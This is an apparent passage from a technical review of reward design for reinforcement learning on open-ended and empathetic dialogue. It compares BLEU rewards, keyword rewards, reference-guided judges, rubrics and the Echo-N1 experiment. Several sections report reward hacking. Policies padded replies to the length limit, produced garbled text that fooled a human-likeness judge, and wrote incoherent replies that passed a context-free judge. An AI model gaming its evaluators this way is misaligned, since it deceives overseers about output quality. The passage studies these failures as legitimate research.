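BLEU works much better on general instructions than this example suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies, and had several language models write references. With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the higher score to the reply the user preferred 74.2% of the time. A scalar reward model with eight billion parameters agreed with users 76.7% of the time, and picking the longer reply agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was over 72% with a single reference from a strong model, but 60.9% with one from a model with half a billion parameters, which is worse than picking the longer reply.

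Chang and colleagues attribute the agreement to facts and formatting. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference and the better reply both contained the figure 6.1 billion and a heading for each language, while the other reply gave wrong figures. A message of condolence contains few facts or headings to match. But facts may not be the whole explanation, because BLEU's choices matched those of reward models most often on writing and coding prompts.

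Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's replies had scored lowest. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. GRPO with the scalar reward model raised it to 45.9, and supervised fine-tuning on the references raised it to 40.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than GRPO with either reward.

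### Choosing which words count

BLEU gives "do not always" as much weight as "grief takes time". RLVRR, a method that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, counts only selected words and adds separate checks on style. Before training, a language model lists the key points that a reply must address and picks short keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The content reward compares their order in the two texts:

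$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

Here $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keywords for point *m* in the order in which they appear in the reference and in the rollout, and LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Suppose R has one key point with the keywords "pet", "hurts", "grief" and "time". A rollout that uses "pet", "grief" and "time" once each, in that order, scores 3/4. If the rollout contains that sequence three times, its list grows to nine keywords and its score falls to 3/9.

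This protection against repetition was essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the simple percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote very long replies that contained more of them, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

For the style reward, the language model writes small Python programs that check a reply for measurable features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each program a weight. The total reward is the average of content and style. Reply B would fail the checks on length and format because it contains a long list of coping steps. Reply A would pass them, but it says "dog" instead of "pet" and contains none of the keywords, so its total is 0.5. Reply C contains "pet" and "hurts", so it scores 0.5 for content, 1 for style and 0.75 in total. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their programs do not test tone, which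 they expect the keywords to capture implicitly. In this example the keywords do not capture tone, which is the main difference between A and C.

The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks of open-ended instructions for two sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references.

| Training | Prompts | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
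| Imitation of references | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU reward | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Jiang and colleagues describe RLVRR as substantially better than imitation trained on ten times the data, but its lead is 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. Its leads at equal data are more impressive, at 4.4 and 3.5 points. RLVRR adds less than 1% to the time of a training step compared with random rewards.

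Chang and colleagues found that a BLEU reward worked better than imitation with Qwen models, while Jiang and colleagues found it clearly worse. The two groups used different prompts, references and benchmarks, and only Chang and colleagues selected prompts on which the model's initial BLEU score was low. Whether rewarding word overlap works better than imitation seems to depend on such details.

### Showing the reference to a judge

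A judge that reads R can recognise that A is a good reply even though A shares no words with R, but it can also misuse R by choosing whichever rollout looks more like it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions to the judge matter. Each judge received a prompt, two replies and a reference, and had to pick the reply that people had preferred. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, across five datasets of human choices.

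The main prompt, RefEval, has the judge use the reference to check facts, work out what makes the reference a good response, and compare each reply with it. Another prompt, RefMatch, has the judge decide only which reply is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. A simpler prompt from earlier work includes the reference but gives little guidance on how to use it. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table gives average accuracy for 11 open models as judges, and for GPT-4o judging with its own references.

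| Prompt to the judge | 11 open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| RefMatch (similarity only) | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |

For the open models, adding a reference with little guidance raised accuracy by only 1.7 points over the standard prompt, while adding one with instructions for using it raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference contains much of the same judging advice, so about 5.4 of the 6.8 points come from the reference and the instructions tied to it.

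Weaker judges gained the most from RefEval. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the standard prompt to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o did worse when judging by similarity alone than when it had no reference. A plausible explanation is that similarity to a strong model's answer helps a weak judge, but looking only for similarity keeps a strong judge from crediting good replies that differ from the reference, which it could otherwise recognise.

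Better references might still help strong judges. A researcher rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for a deliberately misleading dataset, without seeing the replies or the human verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more cases out of 319. However, Shi and colleagues had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so the new references could correct its mistakes but had little chance to introduce others.

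RefEval also tells the judge to discourage content that the reference doesn't contain. This makes sense for a request with a definite answer, where additions are often padding. The rule would count against reply C, because R neither flatters the user nor attacks her sister, and against B's long list, but also against A's question about the dog. A judge that followed it strictly might rate a reply that paraphrased R higher than one that got the user talking.

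The tests are little guide to how often this would happen with emotional support, because they consist of general instructions such as summarising, rewriting, extracting information and answering questions. Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of one of the five datasets, partly because these are more subjective. In others they kept only cases on which human raters largely agreed. These choices make accuracy easier to measure but remove the kind of case in which two different replies are both good.

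### Training with the reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues used the judge to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about 40 dollars. In the first stage, distillation, the policy learned to imitate these references. In the second stage the policy wrote five replies to each instruction and compared all ten possible pairs itself, with the reference in view. The best and worst replies then became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs without assigning a reward to each rollout. For a better reply $y_w$ and a worse reply $y_l$, it minimises

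$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the policy π raises the probability of the better reply by more than that of the worse one, both relative to the starting model π₀, which here is the distilled model. Unlike GRPO, this procedure collected all its pairs before the second stage began, so the policy could not adapt to the judge's mistakes over many rounds.

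The benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a language model to compare a policy's replies with GPT-4's. Every row of the table except the first shows the distilled model after further training with DPO. ROUGE is another measure of word overlap, and ArmoRM is a scalar reward model.

| Source of preferences | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
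| None (distillation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Policy as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Policy as judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Showing the policy the reference while it judged added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. Self-judging without a reference had added much more, between 11.6 and 16.3 points. The further gain is still useful because it brought a small model judging itself level with a reward model that had needed human or AI preference labels. The smallest of the four differences, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Some of the gain may come from imitating DeepSeek-V3 more closely, since its replies score 84.8 and 94.9 on these benchmarks.

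Shi and colleagues also sorted the test prompts by type. The reference helped most with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks it helped the Llama model considerably but the Qwen model less, which they attribute to Llama's more extensive earlier training. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with weaker ones from GPT-4o-mini, the references still added 16.6 points for Llama on Arena-Hard, where coding and mathematics dominate, but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended prompts. A mediocre reference may therefore help a judge catch errors in code but be of little use in choosing between two open-ended replies, which is the case closer to empathetic dialogue.

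### Turning the reference into criteria

If a language model first writes down what is good about R, the judge no longer needs to compare texts at all. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a language model each prompt with a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge could check separately. The model also labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the rollout meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ for the criterion's weight, the reward is

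$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The model phrased the pitfalls positively, so that a response earned the points by avoiding the error.

R might yield four criteria: the reply acknowledges the pain of the loss (essential), mentions that grief takes time (important), recognises that others may not understand (important) and avoids attacking the sister (pitfall). The weights add up to 3.3. Reply A acknowledges the pain and doesn't attack the sister, so it gets 1.9/3.3, or 0.58. Reply C acknowledges the pain and recognises that others may not understand, but it attacks the sister, so it gets 1.7/3.3, or 0.52. If B meets only the last criterion, it gets 0.27.

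These criteria neither penalize nor reward A's question about the dog. That improves on EmpRL and on a strict reading of RefEval's rule, but A still scores barely higher than C. Adding an essential criterion that the reply should invite her to talk about the dog would widen the gap to 0.67 for A versus 0.40 for C. R doesn't invite her to do so, so the model writing the criteria would have to generate that criterion without help from the reference.

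Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations scored with physicians' criteria. In one version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10 instead of a verdict on each. This version did best overall, and the table shows its results on 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
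|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, reference in view | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Criteria written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge either a reference or a list of criteria added about 8 points over the plain judge, and showing it criteria drawn from a reference added 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest criteria scored 32.0% and a judge shown the reference scored 31.7%, which is practically the same, although they write that the criteria significantly outperformed the judge with the reference. Their stronger finding is that criteria written from references did as well as those written by people. A single generic list for all prompts did worse in their main experiments because it missed what each prompt required.

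HealthBench somewhat favours this approach because it grades responses with checklists, which the policy has been trained to satisfy. On the more varied benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues used, a reward modelled on *Rubrics as Rewards* gave the 3B model an average of 28.3, below the scalar reward model's 28.8 and RLVRR's 31.1. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, nevertheless describes criteria in use well beyond soft tasks. In mathematics, for example, they can penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is correct.

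### Criteria from the policy's own rollouts

Criteria can come from a reference that a model writes during training. In *Compute as Teacher* (2026), by Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, the policy writes eight rollouts and the starting model merges them into a single reply. The starting model then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria from that reply. GPT-4o checks each rollout against the criteria, and the reward is the fraction met. The idea is that rollouts differ where the policy is uncertain, so a merged reply can combine the best parts of several.

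In the grieving user's case, this could solve the problem of A's question. One rollout asks about the dog, so the merged reply may ask too, and "asks what the dog was like" can become a criterion. But the starting model is prompted to keep the key insights of every rollout when it merges them. If most rollouts attack the sister, the merged reply may attack her too, and the criteria could then reward such attacks.

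Jayalath and colleagues tested three small models on 500 HealthBench conversations. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with a standard error of about 0.01. For the "equivalence" column, the judge decided whether a rollout was equivalent to the merged reply, instead of checking criteria.

| Model | Untrained | Equivalence | Criteria from merged reply | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
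| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The criteria worked about as well as the physicians' own. For Llama, criteria from the merged reply gave 0.38 and criteria from the question alone gave 0.34, so the merged reply helped. The equivalence test is a weak baseline because its prompt requires answers to mean exactly the same thing, and two good answers to an open question seldom do. Its failure with Llama shows the risk of treating a reference for an open-ended task as the only right answer, but it is little evidence about judges that use the reference more flexibly, as in RefEval.

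As training proceeds, the rollouts become more alike, the merged reply improves on them less, and learning levels off. Jayalath and colleagues also had to subtract 1 from the reward of any reply longer than 750 tokens, because a longer reply can meet more criteria without being better.

The model that merges the rollouts does not receive the user's message, which would matter more for empathetic dialogue than for medical advice. Jayalath and colleagues left the message out after a preliminary test in which including it made almost no difference, but that test used mathematics problems. Their prompts for writing the criteria and for checking them also omit the message. GPT-4o would therefore have to apply one of their sample criteria, "Uses empathetic and appropriate tone", to reply C without being told that the user had lost her dog, or that the sister's offence was a single remark.

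## A fixed reference as the mark to beat: the Echo-N1 experiment

A reward given only for beating the reference does not penalise reply A for asking about the dog when R asks nothing. If the judge thinks the question makes A better than R, A gets the full reward. The result depends heavily on the judge and on how good R is.

The fullest test of this reward in empathetic dialogue is Echo-N1, a companion chatbot from the start-up NatureSelect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on companion chat, role-play and general instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human.

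### Making the references

Zhang and colleagues started with a collection of conversations that human annotators had labelled, and used a language model to pick out those in which the user needed empathy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked on each conversation in two phases. In the critique phase it summarised the user's situation, listed what the user would probably welcome or resent, and set out guidelines for a good reply. It also wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5, with a reason for each grade. The annotator who had labelled the conversation checked the results.

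In the rewrite phase, Gemini revised the weaker replies until it had one "golden" reply per conversation. Revising replies already graded 4 or 5 often made them worse, sometimes lowering them to a 3, so Zhang and colleagues left those unchanged. They paired the golden replies with lower-graded ones to train the judge, and used replies graded 3 as the fixed references for training the policy.

A 3 is a modest grade on the scale in the judge's prompt. A 2 means the reply takes the wrong approach but does no obvious harm, and a 3 means it takes the right approach but has a specific flaw in wording, timing or depth. A 4 requires a reply without obvious errors, and the prompt describes a 5 as almost impossible. R would probably get a 3, because it acknowledges the loss but contains nothing about this particular dog.

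Before training, the policy wrote several replies to each prompt and a judge compared them with the reference. Zhang and colleagues dropped the prompts on which the policy scored high with little variation. They present this as a way to remove poor references, since a reference that nearly every reply beats may be bad. Like DAPO's filter, this step also removes prompts on which nearly every reply would earn the same reward.

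### A judge that infers the user's needs

The empathy judge is a generative reward model, also built on Qwen3-32B. Following its prompt, it first writes a short profile of the user and a short list of their preferences, both inferred from the conversation. It then assesses two replies on three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding the user's view of the situation), emotional (sincere warmth), and motivational (offering care without pushing the user to improve). Finally, it grades both replies from 1 to 5 and picks the better one.

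One of the paper's examples shows how much the judge has to infer. A user with the personality type INTJ is preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam and writes that all the memorising is causing a breakdown. The first reply sympathises and asks whether the user is still memorising. The second calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge infers that the user wants the pain of memorising recognised, and it gives the second reply a 5 and the first a 3, criticising the question for sending the user back to the task. That reading is plausible, but a personality type and one message are little evidence for it, and the question could also have been an invitation to talk.

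Although nobody can verify the best reply, training the judge is close to a verifiable task, because every pair in its data has a label for the better reply. Its reward is a product:

$$R_{\text{judge}} = R_{\text{process}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the verdict is correct}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the judge picks the labelled reply and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{process}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how many of the key reasoning steps the judge included and whether it followed the format. A wrong verdict gets no reward even if the reasoning is good, and a correct verdict with poor reasoning gets little. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol for the verdict's correctness and the policy's reward, but they evaluated this formula by the judge's held-out accuracy, so it appears to describe the judge's training.

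In that test, they fixed $R_{\text{process}}$ at 1, so only the verdict affected the reward. The reward soon levelled off and held-out accuracy then fell, whereas accuracy kept improving with the full formula. Even with labelled answers, rewarding the verdict alone led the judge to rely on stylistic features that did not carry over to new pairs.

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. They first trained a judge with 8 billion parameters and had it write reasoning for many pairs. With some human review, they removed reasoning that reached a wrong verdict or used faulty logic, then began training the 32B judge on the rest.

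### The policy's two rewards

With *x* for the user's latest message, *h* for the earlier conversation, *y* for the rollout and *z* for the reference, the empathy reward is

$$r_{\text{empathy}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p(y \in S \mid x, h) > p(z \in S \mid x, h)\,\big]$$

Here *S* is the set of ideal empathetic replies to this user at this point, and *p* is the judge's estimate that a reply belongs to it. In practice, the judge reads both replies and names the better one. The rollout earns 1 if the judge prefers it, by any margin, and 0 otherwise.

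If the judge prefers A to R and R to B, A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0. The reward for C, which flatters the user, is harder to predict. The judge's prompt requires sincerity but has no specific rule against flattery or taking the user's side in a quarrel, so the judge might rate C as warm and validating.

The second reward depends on a separate judge that decides whether a person or a machine wrote the reply:

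$$r_{\text{human}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p(\text{human} \mid y, h) > p(\text{machine} \mid y, h)\,\big], \qquad R_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{empathy}} + r_{\text{human}}$$

Zhang and colleagues give two descriptions of how the rewards are combined. Their formula adds them, but in their account of the training data, the empathy reward applies to empathetic prompts and the human-likeness reward to small talk. If both rewards apply to every prompt, a rollout that loses to R can still earn 1 by sounding human, which weakens the incentive to beat the reference.

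### An accurate scalar model that rewarded length

Zhang and colleagues compared their generative judge with WorldPM-72B, a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same preference pairs. They tested both models on a familiar set of pairs, which came from the same annotators as the training data, and an unfamiliar set, which used replies by another model, Kimi K2.

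| Judge | Type | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned | scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 32B | generative | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 8B | generative | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | generative | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | generative | 77.7% | 56.6% |

WorldPM appears to beat the 32B judge on both sets, but the scoring rules differ. A generative judge had to pick the better reply in both orders to count as correct, so guessing would get 25%. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so order does not matter and guessing would get 50%. The 32B judge was right in both orders on 69.0% of the pairs of unfamiliar replies. If it got one order right on every remaining pair, it would have been right in 84.5% of single comparisons, so it may have been as accurate as WorldPM on these replies. On familiar replies,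 the same calculation gives at most 96.7%, which is still below WorldPM's score.

The unfamiliar set is probably the better guide to how the 32B judge performs in training. There it compares a reference by Gemini with a rollout by the policy, whose style differs from Gemini's and changes during training. Gemini was far more accurate than the 32B judge on this set, but Zhang and colleagues did not use it as the judge because it needed a prompt of thousands of tokens for every comparison, and its performance collapsed when they shortened the prompt.

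When WorldPM supplied the reward, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, under both GRPO and DAPO. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the preference pairs, in which the better reply was usually the longer one. They checked a sample by hand and found that longer replies often were better, but WorldPM had learned to treat length as the main sign of quality. The familiar test pairs came from the same source, so a preference for length probably helped WorldPM score 98.0% on them.

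With the generative judge, reward rose steadily and the policy's replies did not grow to the length limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generative judges are more robust than scalar ones. However, unlike the basic WorldPM run, this run also compared rollouts with a reference, gave a binary reward and added the reward for sounding human. That last reward could have limited length by itself, since people seldom write pages in a chat. The experiment shows that the complete Echo-N1 reward was more stable than WorldPM's raw score, but not that written reasoning caused the difference.

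### What the reference added

Zhang and colleagues also tested the reference separately, using WorldPM in both runs. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the rollout. In the other, it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the rollout was better than a fixed reference. The reference delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Hacking began after about 3,000 samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the reference.

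Zhang and colleagues explain the delay by arguing that a policy with a reference must beat a solid baseline, so it cannot simply exploit superficial features. This explanation is doubtful for a scalar model. If WorldPM calculates the probability with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, every rollout for a prompt is compared with the same reference score. A higher raw score then always means a higher probability, so the reference does not change the ranking of the rollouts.

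Suppose WorldPM scores the reference R at 3, reply A at 4, the long list in reply B at 6, and reply C at 3. The next table shows the resulting rewards and group-relative advantages.

| Reply | Raw score | Advantage | Probability of beating R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.27 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| B | 6 | +1.34 | 0.95 | +1.22 |
| C | 3 | −1.07 | 0.50 | −1.23 |

B still gets by far the largest push, because WorldPM gives it too much credit for length with or without the reference. The only change is that B's lead shrinks slightly, because the formula compresses large scores. That could slow the growth in length but probably wouldn't stop it. A generative judge, by contrast, can compare the contents of the two replies and detect that B's extra length doesn't help the user.

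In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept WorldPM and the reference but replaced the probability with a binary reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This delayed hacking further than the continuous reward did, possibly because a binary reward doesn't increase with the margin of the win.

The references in these experiments differed from those Echo-N1 used. For the WorldPM runs, Zhang and colleagues took the high-scoring replies from their preference data, whereas the references in the policy's training data had a grade of 3. They did not compare the two, so the experiments do not show whether a mediocre reference protects as well as a good one. They also do not report repeated runs with different random seeds. The onset of hacking can vary from run to run, so a difference of 1,000 samples between two single runs could be partly chance.

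### The human-likeness judge

Zhang and colleagues first used general-purpose models to classify messages as written by a person or a machine. Like WorldPM, these models tested well but failed in training. When such a model supplied the reward, the policy learned to write strange text that the judge classified as human. One example, an emotional speech against secular morality, ends by repeating the word "you" over and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence, and its explanation was that a machine would have written something tidier.

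Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges of their own, a context-free judge that reads only the message and a context-aware judge that also reads the conversation. To train the context-aware judge to detect whether a reply made sense, they included conversations in which they had replaced the user's last message with one from elsewhere. They tested both judges on ordinary messages and on "hard negatives", the strange outputs that had fooled the earlier judge.

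| Judge | Ordinary test | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Context-free judge | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Context-aware judge | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The context-free judge did better on both tests, and much better on the one meant to detect hacking. In training, though, the policy exploited this judge severely, writing replies that sounded natural but did not follow from the conversation. For example, "haha, same here" could pass as human but makes no sense as a reply to someone whose dog has just died. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the context-aware judge, even though it missed more than two thirds of the hard negatives.

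This result is stronger evidence against relying on test accuracy than the WorldPM comparison, because the two judges here had the same form and purpose. The hard negatives came from a policy that had exploited one particular judge. Training a new policy against the new judge exposed different weaknesses, so a high score on the old examples did not prevent exploitation.

### Results on fixed tests

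Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of the model. Besides IFEval, they used ChineseSimpleQA, which measures factual knowledge, and CharacterEval, which here measures how human the model's replies seem. Their private "IQ" test covers reasoning within a conversation, such as remembering earlier facts, keeping track of time and not confusing "I" with "you".

| Model | IFEval | ChineseSimpleQA | CharacterEval | Private IQ test |
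|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.02 | 44.03 | 2.85 | 45.45 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.29 | 42.70 | 3.08 | 29.09 |
| After reinforcement learning (Echo-N1) | 82.61 | 42.63 | 3.12 | 34.55 |

The final model scored almost 11 points lower than the base model on the IQ test. The loss came from fine-tuning, which lowered the score by 16 points before reinforcement learning recovered about 5 of them. Zhang and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, which was dominated by role-play and contained only 4.45% companion chat. All the scores they report on this test are consistent with it having 55 questions. If it did, the model went from 25 correct answers to 16 and then to 19, and a recovery of three answers could be chance.

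The main empathy result comes from a private test in which two models answer the same final message of a conversation and a language model picks the better reply. Echo-N1 won 79.9% of its comparisons with the base model and 95.5% of those with Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial companion model from ByteDance. It won only 38.0% against Kimi K2.

Comparing Echo-N1 with the fine-tuned model it started from is a better measure of the effect of reinforcement learning. Echo-N1 won 65.9% of the time, a clear improvement, though smaller than its 79.9% win rate against the base model. These results are hard to reconcile because the base model beat the fine-tuned model 64.8% of the time. Given those last two rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that Echo-N1 would beat the fine-tuned model about 88% of the time. The judge's choices therefore do not reflect a single scale of quality, and any one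 of these win rates is an uncertain measure of how much better Echo-N1 is.

### Results in simulated conversations

Zhang and colleagues also tested whole conversations with simulated users, in an early version of the EMPA benchmark. One model plays the user, a second directs the plot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks the user's cognitive, affective and proactive needs. To solve a case, the tested model must make enough total progress on these needs. It must also either work consistently in the right direction or bring the user close to having no needs left. Conversations last 12 to 45 turns.

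The base model solved none of the 30 cases, Doubao solved 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a contestant, solved 28. Zhang and colleagues write that Echo-N1 solved 14, or 46.7%, but their table of individual cases lists 17 successes. Either number is a large improvement on the base model's zero, even with so few cases. In the case table, 9 of Echo-N1's 13 failures reached the 45-turn limit.

The team also combines nine measures into an overall score, on which 100 marks the standard for good support and higher scores are possible.

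| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102.3 | 69.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.0 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 |
| Echo-N1 | 94.5 | 34.6 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 27.4 | 19.4 | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 14.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the outcome score that Echo-N1 achieves top-tier results by a roundabout route, but the score considerably understates how much need Echo-N1 left unmet. The score averages three measures, and one of them, the net total of points gained on the three needs, raises Echo-N1's average a great deal. Echo-N1 got 145.6 on this measure, more than any other model and well above Gemini's 124.2. The total has no upper limit and grows with every turn that makes progress, and Echo-N1's conversations averaged 32 turns to Gemini's 22. On the measure of how far the user's needs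 had fallen by the end, Echo-N1 scored 69.8 and Gemini 92.6.

In the conversations, Echo-N1 helped simulated users see their problems differently but made little or even negative progress on their need for emotional acceptance. This weakness is unexpected because the empathy judge was prompted to value emotional resonance and avoid overly rational replies. Zhang and colleagues call the weakness a major bottleneck, although elsewhere in the paper they praise the model's resilience in difficult emotional cases.

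One possible cause is that Echo-N1 trained only on single replies. For each prompt, the policy read a stored conversation and wrote the next message, and the user never answered. If reply A asks what the dog was like, the judge can assess how the question reads, but the policy never has to respond to an answer. Zhang and colleagues name training in live simulated conversations as a next step. Wang and colleagues had already done this with RLVER.

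Echo-N1 trained on single replies and not with the simulated users, so its gains cannot come from learning what pleases them, as RLVER's could. The test is still not fully independent of the training. The judge's prompt divides empathy into almost the same three parts as the benchmark does, so both depend on one team's idea of good support.

Both also depend on Gemini, which wrote and graded the references, scored the team's private tests and tracked the users' needs in the simulation. A policy that had learned to produce responses Gemini rates highly would have an advantage in all of these. The paper's best check is a panel of four models, including Gemini, that rated whole conversations out of 100. The panel gave Echo-N1 75, the base model 52 and Doubao 62. These ratings support a real improvement and put Echo-N1 much closer to Doubao than the benchmark score does.

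The simulated test did not include the model with fine-tuning alone, so the rise from 14.8 to 72.6 combines the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made the model worse on the private tests, which suggests that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning also made the model sound more human, which may have helped with simulated users. Zhang and colleagues also report no human ratings of Echo-N1's replies, although their conclusion lists human evaluation as part of the test suite.

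### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have repeated the fixed-reference experiment. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up, examines the benchmark but not the reward. Its leaderboard repeats the earlier scores for the base model, Doubao, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, but omits Echo-N1. Echo-N1's score of 72.6 would place it below DeepSeek V3 (78.4) and well above GPT-4o (33.7). Newer general-purpose models score much higher than Echo-N1, including Claude 4.6 Opus (107.2) and GPT-5.2 Pro (97.6).

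Two tests in the follow-up give some reason to trust the benchmark, though the only human review was a small pilot. In one test, the team kept a reply fixed and changed what the simulated user needed, and the reply's score fell in 72.5% of 251 cases. In the other, they replaced 98 replies with empty comfort, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6% of cases. None of these replacements was designed to take the user's side against someone else, so the test does not show whether the benchmark would penalise reply C.

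For comparison, the *EMPA* paper reports that a language model judging without explicit criteria scored the hollow replies an average of 1.65 points higher than the originals. That would be a serious concern for any reward based on a judge's overall impression. However, in their text, Zhang and colleagues attribute the same figures to one component of the benchmark's own score, so it is unclear which they measured.

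The team's later method, MICA, is no longer limited to single replies, but it also drops the reference response. Because it changes both, it doesn't show whether the fixed reference helped.

Other researchers still use scalar reward models for emotional support. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains one on pairs of counselling replies and uses it in GRPO, with a second reward for writing out the reasoning in a set format. The reward model's training loss includes a term that keeps the scale of its scores from drifting, but this would not stop the reward model from learning to prefer long replies.

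A judge's training data may matter as much as its form. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 2,800 preference pairs to train a model that writes criteria for judging replies. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 reply to the same point in a conversation with a human user, and three people judge each pair of replies by majority vote. The preferred replies average 76 words and the others 70, so a model trained on these pairs should be less likely than WorldPM to treat length as a sign of quality.

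## How a win-or-lose reward behaves in training

A win-against-reference reward like Echo-N1's is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout to the reference response and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a prompt is therefore the probability *p* that a rollout beats the reference, and the reward's variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This probability rises when the policy improves, but also when the trainer picks a worse reference or a more lenient judge.

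Most experiments on binary rewards use mathematics or programming, where researchers can check afterwards which verdicts were wrong. Comparable measurements don't appear to exist for empathetic dialogue, so the derivations below are predictions when applied to dialogue.

### What counts as a win

In the Echo-N1 formula, Zhang and colleagues reward only a strict win, so a tie gets no reward. Jia and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a judge scores both texts from 0 to 10, possibly several times, and a rollout wins only if it scores higher every time. PEER has a looser rule and rewards any reply at least as good as the reference.

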